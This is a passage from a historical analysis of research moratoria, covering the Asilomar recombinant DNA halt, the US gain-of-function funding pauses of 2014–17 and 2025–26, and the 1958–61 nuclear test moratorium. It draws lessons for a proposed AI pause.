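It is unclear whether anyone could have called a useful halt much sooner. Baltimore told Grace that the new methods completely surprised him, and that he probably would have heard if somebody had predicted them. Yet in November 1969 Peter Lobban, a Stanford student, had proposed joining genes from different organisms, partly so that bacteria could make human hormones. Nobody foresaw how easy EcoRI would make this. A cautious biologist in 1970 could have described the danger but would have struggled to predict when it would arrive.

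### What went on during the halt

Scientists did much of the work on risk by letter. Two of the people preparing for Asilomar wrote to colleagues to ask what might go wrong. Allan Campbell, a Stanford biologist, described an extremely small chance that spreading the genes for fixing nitrogen would upset the chemical cycles on which life depends, and wrote that a few thousand extra cancer deaths seemed less significant by comparison. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist, worried that gut bacteria able to digest cellulose would deprive people of roughage and cause bowel disease. Ananda Chakrabarty, who was interested in making such bacteria, replied that they might help feed countries short of food. The letters lengthened the conference's list of possible dangers, but nobody had measured how likely any of them was.

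Meanwhile, Stanford was trying to patent the method. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's technology licensing, had read about the frog experiment in the *New York Times* and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to take part. Cohen submitted his invention disclosure on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter was published with his and Boyer's signatures. Stanford applied for the patent in November, shortly before the legal deadline.

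The patent application did not break the moratorium, which covered only experiments, but it was awkward for the organisers. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims to be inventors, and Morrow wrote to Berg about it in January. Two weeks before the conference, Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on how it might look to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025) says a Stanford organiser kept quiet about the patent because the news might have made the meeting look like a scheme to lift the moratorium for profit. This must be Berg, the only organiser from Stanford.

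Nothing suggests that Berg wanted the money. He was not one of the inventors and had reservations about patenting academic work. But most people at Asilomar helped decide when and how to resume the research without knowing that some of their colleagues' institutions stood to gain. The US patent office approved most of the claims about the process on 31 March 1975, a month after the conference. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech a year later.

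The moratorium also did not restrain secret military laboratories. Berg and the other organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda because they felt they had no control over it. Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*, quotes Baltimore later admitting that they had believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone was obeying the treaty against biological weapons. But the Soviet Union had a large weapons programme. Its scientists spent years trying to create a virus with genetic material from two or more organisms, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review from the Federation of American Scientists. After the Soviet Union fell, outsiders learned that the programme had used recombinant DNA techniques. Claims that everyone observed the 1974 halt can therefore apply only to laboratories whose work other scientists could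 see.

Some participants did raise the military danger. The working group on plasmids recommended a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency asking whether the existing treaty covered recombinant DNA. He later told Grace that natural organisms would still be a more promising source of weapons. If he was right, luck limited the consequences of the moratorium's failure to reach the Soviet programme.

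### How the halt ended

The Asilomar conference opened on 24 February 1975 with about 150 people, 16 of them journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). The signatories had called for both the halt and the meeting in their July 1974 letter, so biologists had known since then roughly when a decision would come. Berg saw no clear consensus over the first three days. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists and their institutions might be liable if an experiment hurt someone, and Berg thought this changed the outcome dramatically.

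The organisers wrote a statement and planned to issue it as their own because they expected to lose a vote on it. Then one of them, Sydney Brenner, asked for a vote. One observer counted no more than five or six people opposing any part of the statement. Cohen later remembered voting no alongside only Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. He also said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak, so the statement may have had less support than the vote suggested.

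Berg and colleagues argued that precautions should match the estimated risk. Their statement describes four grades of containment and lists a few experiments that biologists should not yet do.

| Grade | Examples | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes, including most cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets, no drawing up liquids by mouth |
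| Moderate | Animal viruses, and DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, low air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened bacteria |
| High | Altered organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological harm | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, and more than ten litres of culture able to make harmful products | None yet adequate |

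Biologists' most important new idea was to weaken *E. coli* so that it would barely survive outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The statement required these weakened bacteria for most experiments with animal viruses, but nobody had finished making them, so that part of the moratorium continued in practice. For DNA from mammals and birds, the rules became stricter than during the halt, when the signatories had asked only for careful thought. Watson remembered the whole delay as lasting a couple of years.

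The statement served as a guide while NIH wrote formal rules. Its new advisory committee first met on 28 February, the day after the conference closed. That summer, 48 biologists complained that the committee's draft would substantially lower safety standards, and the committee revised it. NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976, nearly two years after the letter.

These guidelines set two scales of containment, according to the National Library of Medicine. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, for the most dangerous microbes. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. EK2 strains had to be so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and feeding tests in animals had to confirm that EK3 strains were safe. NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules.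 Companies faced no such threat, but Berg said they complied anyway because they would have faced pickets and closure if neighbours had caught them breaking the rules.

Politicians proposed federal laws, but none passed. In the summer of 1976, however, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned recombinant DNA research for three months, then extended the ban to six. Researchers at Harvard and MIT thus faced a second halt soon after NIH had issued its rules, this time imposed by the city rather than by scientists.

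Commercial pressure also tested the guidelines. In 1977 a rumour spread that UCSF scientists had broken them, and the university investigated. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* explains that a researcher in the race to clone insulin had used a plasmid that was approved but not yet certified, unaware of the difference. Stanford had argued that it could use its patent to make companies follow the safety rules, but a patent licence could do little to prevent an honest mistake in a university laboratory.

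Berg thought that most scientists probably considered the rules unnecessary by then. The guidelines allowed for regular review, and NIH had changed them nearly thirty times by 2010. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools included them in lessons. Berg told Grace that the general rules were gone and that the committee mainly oversaw gene therapy, but the Harvard geneticist George Church told her that every experiment still needed approval.

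Safety probably did not depend on the weakened bacteria. Church and his colleagues later found that disabled strains could survive by feeding on the contents of wild *E. coli* that had broken open. The barrier was weaker than biologists had believed, yet no outbreak followed, which is further evidence that the original danger was small.

It also raises doubts about what would have happened if the danger had been large. Grace imagines that organisms escape once a month and that better precautions halve the rate. The precautions would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by about a month. The conference prohibited some experiments, so it might have prohibited more if the evidence had looked worse. But many participants wanted to get back to work and keep regulators out, and Grace could not say whether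 they would have shut down a large part of their own field.

### What the participants thought afterwards

Berg later acknowledged that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but he thought caution was sensible when they had no data. He thought the halt succeeded because scientists raised the problem themselves before critics could, which won public trust and settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He also told Grace that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public before commercial interests become involved. He held this view partly because he believed Congress had lost interest in banning the research once people saw its commercial prospects.

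Commercial interests were already involved by the time of the conference, and Berg had kept quiet about them because he feared the news would derail it. His experience supports acting before money is at stake, but it also shows how quickly that opportunity can pass. When the moratorium began, only about a year after Cohen and Boyer announced their method, Stanford's patent claim was already under way.

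Watson signed the letter but came to think the halt itself had been a mistake. He soon opposed all regulation of the work, and in 1979 he wrote that he "would not spend a penny" looking for diseases caused by recombinant DNA. He thought scientists should go ahead until they encountered serious harm. He was right that the danger was small, but his rule would be bad for organisms that can spread. Berg pointed out that nobody can make a purely local change to a microbe, so the first proof of serious harm might come too late to undo the harm.

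Cohen's criticism was mostly about the conference. He complained of an "almost religious fervor" and said organisers had turned a scientific question into a witch hunt. Boyer called the week a nightmare and the whole exercise counterproductive. Both men had a connection to the patent, though Cohen said he would not profit from it personally. Berg's reputation rested partly on Asilomar's success. Cohen's and Boyer's complaints are a reason to run such a meeting differently, but they don't show that a seven-month delay was too long.

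The scientists' later reactions also bear on whether one pause makes people readier for another. In 1985 William Blanpied, of the US National Science Foundation, said that Singer had sworn not to touch another public policy issue for 100 years. His colleague Paul Chapin said that many scientists were so bitter that they had vowed never to take such a position again. These remarks are second-hand. Blanpied also described Baltimore as very negative, but Baltimore later said he was proud of having involved the public.

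Admiration for the conference has outlasted the bitterness. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that its legacy is less its particular rules than its approach to scientific self-regulation, which people still hold up as a model. Berg himself doubted that the model would work for disputes like the one over embryonic stem cells, where people disagree about ethics and religion as well as danger.

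## The historical record of the gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17

Virologists tried something like the Asilomar approach in January 2012, when leading influenza researchers around the world agreed to stop certain experiments on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who stopped before anyone did the experiment they feared most, the virologists stopped only after two groups had made viruses that spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Critics feared that such a virus could start a deadly pandemic if it escaped, according to WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013).

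Both papers appeared in 2012, while the halt was still in force, so it did not keep the results secret. In March of that year, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, met behind closed doors to review revised versions of the papers and advise on whether and how to release them. NSABB (2012) records the board's reasoning.

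Forty researchers ended the halt in January 2013 with a letter to *Science* and *Nature*. They wrote that some countries had met the halt's aims and others were close (Cossins, *Bird Flu Research to Resume*). Work would restart only in countries with clear safety rules, a condition that at first excluded the United States (SEJ, *Controversial Bird Flu Research To Resume*). Fouchier expected European laboratories to begin within weeks (Popular Science, *Flu Researchers Say*).

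The US health department soon adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund this kind of H5N1 research, and in February 2013 the White House published a draft system for screening other risky experiments (WFSU, 2013). By August the same scientists wanted to try similar work on H7N9, a bird flu that had infected more than 130 people and killed 43 since March. *Scientists plan controversial lab-made bird flu* (Neergaard, 2013) reported that the government promised extra scrutiny before the work began. The researchers were responding to a new outbreak, so their plans are poor evidence that the halt had created a backlog.

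### Accidents in other work

The funding pause of October 2014 followed accidents unrelated to the ferret studies. In June 2014, according to Akst, an accident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed as many as 75 scientists to anthrax. A few weeks later, Food and Drug Administration staff found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* also mentions a mishap with avian flu at a government laboratory.

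That summer's Ebola outbreak in West Africa was also an argument for continuing the research. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record that the board's chair, Samuel Stanley, cited it as a reason to study dangerous pathogens.

When the pause began, the contested viruses had existed for at least two years and nine months, and two groups had published how they made them. A pause could limit how many more such viruses laboratories created and stored, but it could not withdraw the papers. The pause therefore came after the capability but before the harm, since no enhanced virus had caused an outbreak.

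### What the pause covered

Officials chose influenza, SARS and MERS because all three can spread through the air and might cause a pandemic. The influenza category included every strain, however mild. The pause left out computer modelling, work on isolated genes and most monitoring of viruses in nature, according to the U.S. government's November 2014 FAQ.

The pause otherwise depended on federal funding. NIH gave neither new nor continuation funding to projects covered by the pause. Officials stopped affected work under government contracts but only asked grant holders to stop, so a scientist with a grant could carry on until the money ran out.

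Privately funded laboratories could ignore the request, as could foreign laboratories that didn't need American money. Fouchier's laboratory apparently did need it, because he said in 2017 that the pause had put some of his approved proposals on hold. Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a leading critic of the research, wanted the government to extend the moratorium to privately funded work.

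Any agency head could also exempt a project by declaring in writing that it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office said that the government did not want to hinder preparations for seasonal flu.

Sources give two figures for the number of projects affected. In November 2014 the U.S. Government reported that NIH had initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, and warned that the number could change as NIH discussed the details with researchers. In December 2017 NIH director Francis Collins told reporters that the pause had affected 21 studies. The second figure is better because NIH had finished those discussions by then. The two figures may not cover exactly the same projects, though, since Collins spoke of proposed studies and the earlier document was about ongoing projects.

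Collins added that NIH had eventually funded 10 of the 21 through exemptions. Almost half of the work thus restarted before the pause ended, even though the exemptions were meant for urgent cases. At most 11 of these studies were still waiting in December 2017. Other work could still have built up, because NIH kept accepting applications during the pause and told reviewers not to lower a project's score for falling under it. Staff could also help applicants shift their projects to experiments that the pause did not cover, which would have reduced any backlog.

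### Why the pause lasted three years

The funding pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Nobody had to show that the experiments were safe or that laboratories had become more careful. This made it easy to tell when the condition had been met, but it let officials choose the date.

They first had to decide how dangerous the research was, and the two sides were very far apart. At the board's meeting on 22 October 2014, Lipsitch said that nobody had yet made a quantitative estimate of the risk of a pandemic from a laboratory escape. He offered a rough one for a year of influenza research at a single high-containment laboratory. His method amounts to

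expected deaths = P(worker infected) × P(pandemic follows) × share of people infected × share of them who die × world population

Lipsitch put the first probability at 0.2 percent, using CDC records, and the second at 5 to 60 percent. Together they give a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that a year's work at the laboratory starts a pandemic. He assumed that 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people would catch the virus and that 1 to 60 percent of those infected would die. Multiplying these factors gives about 1,700 to 1.9 million expected deaths per year of work. The minutes give the toll of a pandemic as 2 million to 140 million, but the factors they list imply 17 million to 1.6 billion.

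The largest source of this thousandfold range is uncertainty about the death rate. That rate would depend on a virus nobody had made, and Lipsitch noted that researchers could not predict how virulent an altered virus would be. The estimate also leaves out precautions such as vaccinating laboratory workers. On the other hand, he thought the CDC data missed some infections.

Paul Duprex, a virologist at Boston University, argued for the research at the same meeting. He said it had helped with vaccines and with monitoring wild viruses, that scientists could do it safely, and that it had caused no catastrophe. He also complained that "gain of function" was too broad a term, since it could describe the work that led to the measles vaccine. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against Lipsitch's estimate. Even if the risk of a pandemic were 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, there would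 be about a 90% chance of no pandemic in 100 laboratory-years.

Lipsitch suggested a different test of the benefits: comparing a research programme that used only safer methods with one that also included gain-of-function experiments. The question would be whether those experiments produced more useful knowledge than the safer work they displaced. This is a fairer comparison than asking whether the experiments have any benefit, since almost any research has some.

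The government originally planned six months for recommendations and three more for writing the policy. But five days after the announcement, Hebbeler told the board that its final recommendations were due in August 2015, about four months later than the plan implied. The actual process took much longer.

| Step | Date | Months since the pause began |
|---|---|---|
| The board agrees how to assess the risks and benefits | 5 May 2015 | 6.5 |
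| A contractor presents its assessment | 7 January 2016 | 15 |
| The board completes its recommendations | June 2016 | 20 |
| The White House issues guidance to departments | 9 January 2017 | 27 |
| The health department adopts a framework and NIH ends the pause | 19 December 2017 | 38 |

The board spent the first six and a half months agreeing on the method set out in NSABB (2015). The contractor, Gryphon Scientific, then took eight months to produce an assessment of about 1,000 pages. The firm measured how much riskier work on enhanced viruses was than work on the natural ones (Casagrande, 2016, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*). The board also had an ethics paper to consider. According to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), the board discussed its draft at a public symposium in March 2016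 and met in May to settle the text.

Officials spent much of this time on a question they had to answer before they could write a sensible policy. The delay after June 2016 is harder to defend. The government had planned to turn the recommendations into policy in three months, but it took 18. The White House issued its guidance days before the Obama administration left office, and the health department took another 11 months to produce a six-page framework. The change of administration probably contributed to the delay, though the official notices do not explain it.

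The exemptions may also have made officials feel less urgency, because once NIH had exempted about half of the studies, fewer researchers had a direct reason to press for an end to the pause. But the pause was still hard on those who were waiting. Duprex described colleagues whose work was in limbo and who had spent much of their time justifying it.

### The review that replaced the pause

The new framework set up the potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight (P3CO) review. The review was broader than the pause because it covered any pathogen, but it applied only if the enhanced pathogen was likely both to spread widely among people and to cause serious illness or death. Many experiments on milder flu strains would have fallen under the pause but not the review.

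The review came after a proposal had passed ordinary scientific review. If staff at the funding agency thought a project might create, transfer or use such a pathogen, they sent it to a group of experts at the health department. The group considered eight criteria, which CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* and Scientific American describe between them:

- Independent experts have judged the research scientifically sound.
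- The pathogen could credibly cause a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
- The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
- The researchers will communicate their results responsibly.
- The funding arrangements allow continued oversight.
- The work is ethically justifiable.

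The group's recommendation was not binding on the agency that would pay for the work.

The fourth criterion drew the sharpest objection. Lipsitch pointed out that only a dangerous experiment can show for certain whether a particular wild strain could easily evolve to spread between mammals, so a researcher who asked that question could always say that no safer method would answer it. He thought the question was of little use, because every wild strain is different. His objection shows why it matters who chooses the question, since reviewers who accept a narrow one have already accepted much of the case for the experiment.

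Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the third criterion insufficient to protect the public because it required reviewers to consider whether the benefits justified the risks but did not explicitly require the benefits to be greater. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the requirement for a review before funding but would have liked to see the system working before the moratorium ended. He also worried about an exemption for surveillance work. Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, a former member of the advisory board, was most concerned about publication. He thought scientists could do the work safely but that the framework did not settle which results they should keep from the public.

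Scientists who did the research were mostly relieved. Fouchier was happy to see things moving, and Kawaoka planned to propose experiments he had been unable to do during the pause. Duprex welcomed the clarity but hoped the process would not become too bureaucratic. Collins played down the change. NIH had been approving some studies case by case throughout the pause, and he saw the framework as a way to make that regular.

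If Collins was right, the three-year pause mainly produced a formal version of a procedure that NIH had already improvised. Lipsitch was only slightly more positive, calling it "a small step forward". Neither man had changed his position on the research.

The review then drew criticism for its secrecy. By early 2019 the government had approved funding for two bird flu groups, including Kawaoka's, and Lipsitch and Inglesby complained in a newspaper article that the work had moved ahead quietly (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Transparency needed around potentially dangerous experiments on deadly viruses*). By January 2023 the department had reviewed only three proposals in five years, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*, whereas the pause had covered 21 studies. The narrower definition may explain much of the difference,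 but agencies may also have failed to refer projects they should have.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, could not rule that out. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that the policy was unclear about how the department reviewed and approved proposals, among other gaps. *High Risk Research* (2026), also from GAO, found that the department still did not consistently disclose how it weighed risks or how many projects involved such pathogens. Without that information, outsiders could not tell whether the P3CO review made the research safer.

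### A second halt and a new policy

The White House tried to replace the system in May 2024. Its new policy combined oversight of enhanced pathogens with that of other research that people could misuse, and covered risks to farming and the economy as well as to health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025). Institutions had a year to prepare before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

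On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June NIH terminated support for such research in countries of concern and countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest at least until the new policy was in place. This second halt was stricter than the first in one respect, because NIH refused to consider any exceptions.

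Its exit condition was almost the same, and the government again missed its deadline. The 120 days ran out in early September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy as a contractor for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The science office approved a policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the administration released it eight days later.

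The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces a case-by-case review of the most worrying experiments with a ban on federal funding for them. The ban covers seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it hardier or easier to spread;
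- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has died out or that people have eradicated.

The ban covers an experiment only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". Research that might meet the definition goes to a new independent body, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. Institutions that fail to report banned research can lose their federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

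The policy still binds only recipients of federal money. The government acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would require a new law, which Lipsitch had in effect asked for in 2017. The policy only strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow the rules, although ignoring them could affect their chances of federal funding later.

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), he concludes that the policy prohibits experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, the government banned funding for the ferret work 14 years after the first halt, having twice allowed it to resume in between.

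Other critics of the research were less satisfied. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, thought the policy left so much uncertain that it could turn out either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believed it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Both complaints stem from the definition, which requires officials to weigh an experiment's possible consequences, including any contribution to medicines and vaccines, before they can say whether the ban applies. Reviewers had to make much the same judgement under the 2017 framework.

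The 2025 halt shows how much research a broad definition can cover. It suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2014 pause covered only three viruses, so it could not have stopped these projects, but it would also have missed a dangerous experiment on any other virus.

Each halt had its own cause, so the fact that one followed another is weak evidence for Katja Grace's view that one pause makes the next easier. Suspicion that covid had come from a laboratory added to the pressure for the 2025 halt. The earlier halts left behind an advisory board experienced in the subject and definitions that officials could revise, but they did not produce agreement about which experiments are worth the risk.

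In late 2026 the second funding halt was still in force. The suspended projects must wait until agencies have issued their own rules and set up the new review. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives a deadline of 120 days for those rules, which falls in November 2026, but the policy itself allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. If agencies take the full 180 days, the halt will have lasted about 20 months from the executive order.

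## The historical record of the nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

Nuclear tests had already done harm when the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing in the autumn of 1958, whereas neither biology moratorium followed an injury from the experiments it covered. The nuclear moratorium also depended on restraint by enemies, who had military reasons to resume testing and could not be sure whether the other side was testing underground.

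### Why the powers stopped

Fallout became a public issue in 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo in the Pacific. Its yield was 15 megatons, almost twice what the testers had expected. Fallout spread for hundreds of miles and reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, one of whose crew died (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, denied that testing damaged anyone's health, although its own studies had raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. In 2001 a US government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

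President Dwight Eisenhower was interested in a halt partly because of how the tests made his country look. In 1954 he complained that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But the AEC and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and he was reluctant to overrule them.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own nuclear tests. It had just finished one series, and an American series was about to start. Australia's prime minister, Menzies (1961), later cited this timing in *Nuclear Test* as a sign of cynicism. The same month, White House science advisers gave Eisenhower a military argument for stopping. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, so a ban would leave it with important advantages.

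That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether secret tests could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send inspectors. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the opening of treaty talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). All three powers hurried through more tests before the talks opened.

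### Late for two dangers, early for a third

The moratorium began after earlier tests had already released fallout, but it was still worthwhile. Each atmospheric test added to the harm, so people could expect some benefit as soon as testing stopped.

The hydrogen bomb was also an existing danger. The United States first tested one in 1952, and all three powers had exploded one by the time the moratorium began. Bethe told the State Department in November 1958 that the United States had weapons of "every type in every yield". Halting tests did not remove any bombs from the stockpiles. Eisenhower admitted when he offered to suspend testing that a suspension was not in itself a measure of disarmament.

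The third danger was what further tests would make possible, and here the halt came early. Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted small battlefield weapons. Air Force planners wanted to test warheads for the future Minuteman missile. For the Soviet side, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), a secret American assessment, lists nuclear defences against missiles, lighter warheads and designs that used less scarce material. Soviet scientists also wanted a 100-megaton bomb. None was wholly new, though, since each built on existing weapons, so someone who feared nuclear war in general could fairly call the halt late throughout.

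These differences affected who wanted the halt to last. The halt relieved people who feared fallout but did little about the stockpiles. Weapons designers lost the most from it, and they could see what they were giving up.

### Promises without a treaty

The three governments never signed an agreement to stop. Each made its own declaration, with its own way out.

| Date | Government | Promise | What would release it |
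|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | United States and United Kingdom | No tests for a year from 31 October | A Soviet test |
| August 1959 | Soviet Union | Not to resume testing | Tests by the Western powers |
| August 1959 | United Kingdom | No tests | An end to useful talks at Geneva |
| December 1959 | United States | No tests without notice | A public announcement |

Khrushchev agreed in 1958 to the date for the talks but not to a moratorium, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985). The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened, but the halt survived its first week because the United States chose not to resume its own tests. A few days later, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any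 obligation to suspend testing, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped testing.

Eisenhower had originally set two conditions for renewing the halt each year as part of a treaty: a working inspection system and progress on wider arms control. At the end of 1959, no inspection system was working and there was still no treaty. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, had called on television for the United States to resume testing, perhaps underground. The Defense Department also wanted to resume. But Eisenhower had a summit and a trip to Russia ahead of him, and Vice President Nixon thought announcing new tests would be hard to reconcile with either.

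Eisenhower settled on a compromise. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he said that the moratorium would expire on 31 December and that the United States would then be free to resume testing, but would announce any tests in advance. The halt continued for another 20 months, longer than the 14 months it had lasted under the original American promise. A moratorium can evidently last beyond its formal terms when nobody wants the blame for ending it. But by then no treaty prevented either side from testing, and the United States was no longer bound by its promise not to test.

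France had not promised to refrain from testing, and it tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and its fourth in April 1961. Since the Soviet promise depended on what "the Western powers" did, these tests gave Moscow a possible excuse to resume. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator at Geneva, accused the United States and the United Kingdom of prolonging the talks to give their ally time, and said that more French tests might force his government to resume testing.

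The Soviet Union repeated the threat on 15 May 1961. That September, the American negotiator Charles Stelle pointed out that France had not tested again before the Soviet Union resumed, according to a chronology in a document archive hosted by ICAAD. The French tests therefore look more like a pretext than a cause. They still exposed a weakness in the moratorium, which bound three countries while a fourth was developing nuclear weapons.

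### The dispute over underground explosions

Atmospheric tests were hard to hide, but an underground test shook the ground much as a small earthquake does, and the Geneva experts had little experience with such tests. Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, told colleagues that the experts had judged their monitoring system largely on evidence from a single underground test, according to the official record (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Meeting*).

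American tests in October 1958 then appeared to show that the experts had been too optimistic. Air Force analysts calculated that the Soviet Union had many more small earthquakes than anyone had thought, each of which might be mistaken for a bomb or hide one. The United States presented these findings at Geneva in January 1959. Soviet negotiators challenged the numbers and refused to reopen the technical questions. The numbers were indeed much too high, but the Air Force's work was so secret that no review found the error for several years.

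A second problem was that a country could, in theory, muffle an underground test. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that setting off the bomb inside an enormous cavity could cut the signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton explosion look like half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, which one of Eisenhower's disarmament advisers thought would be almost impossible to dig, but nobody could find a flaw in the theory. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that inspectors would have to examine about 1,715 tremors a year to have any real chance of catching tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible.

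Officials who wanted a treaty had a different standard. Herter argued that an imperfect system would do if it made a cheat afraid of being caught. By 1960 the United States was asking for about 20 inspections a year, enough to cover a fifth of the unexplained tremors above a certain size. The Soviet Union offered three. Suppose a country held five secret tests in a year and inspectors chose among 100 tremors at random. They would have about a two in three chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections, but only about one in seven with three. They would still have to find proof at the site, and Harold Brown, a scientist on the American delegation, rated their chances of that as very small.

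The two sides came closest to agreement in the spring of 1960. The United States proposed a treaty that would ban tests above ground, tests under water, and underground tests of more than about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted on condition that all parties suspend smaller underground tests while scientists studied how to detect them, and Eisenhower agreed to a one-year suspension. He and Khrushchev were to settle the number of inspections, among other things, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

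When the talks resumed in March 1961, the new president, John F. Kennedy, offered to reduce the inspections to as few as 12. But Tsarapkin withdrew his government's earlier agreement to a single neutral administrator and demanded a committee of three, one of them Soviet, that could act only unanimously. This would have let Moscow block any inspection. In June Khrushchev told Kennedy that he would drop the demand only if the test ban became part of talks on complete disarmament, which were likely to take years.

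Better science might have helped if it had come earlier. In 1962 the American research programme Vela showed that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than the Americans had believed, and the United States reduced its demand to eight to ten inspections. Kennedy was privately willing to accept five, but the Soviet negotiators would not go above three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was, an objection that better science could not have removed. Still, the negotiators spent much of the halt arguing over data that turned out to be wrong, which gives some support to the commenter on Katja Grace's post who wanted plans for verifying an AI pause before the pause itself.

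### Preparing to test during the halt

The moratorium stopped only test explosions. In December 1959 Eisenhower said the United States would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. In terms of the overhang theory, designs kept improving while the tests that would turn them into weapons were on hold.

The Americans were much less careful with their test sites. *Public Announcement of EPG Phase-Down*, a draft AEC announcement by Bankhardt (1959), describes the state of the sites at the end of that year. At Eniwetok, the Pacific proving ground, the AEC had sent usable equipment elsewhere and mothballed the rest, and it needed about 400 contractors to maintain what was left. In Nevada, crews kept digging so that underground tests could resume within a few months of a decision.

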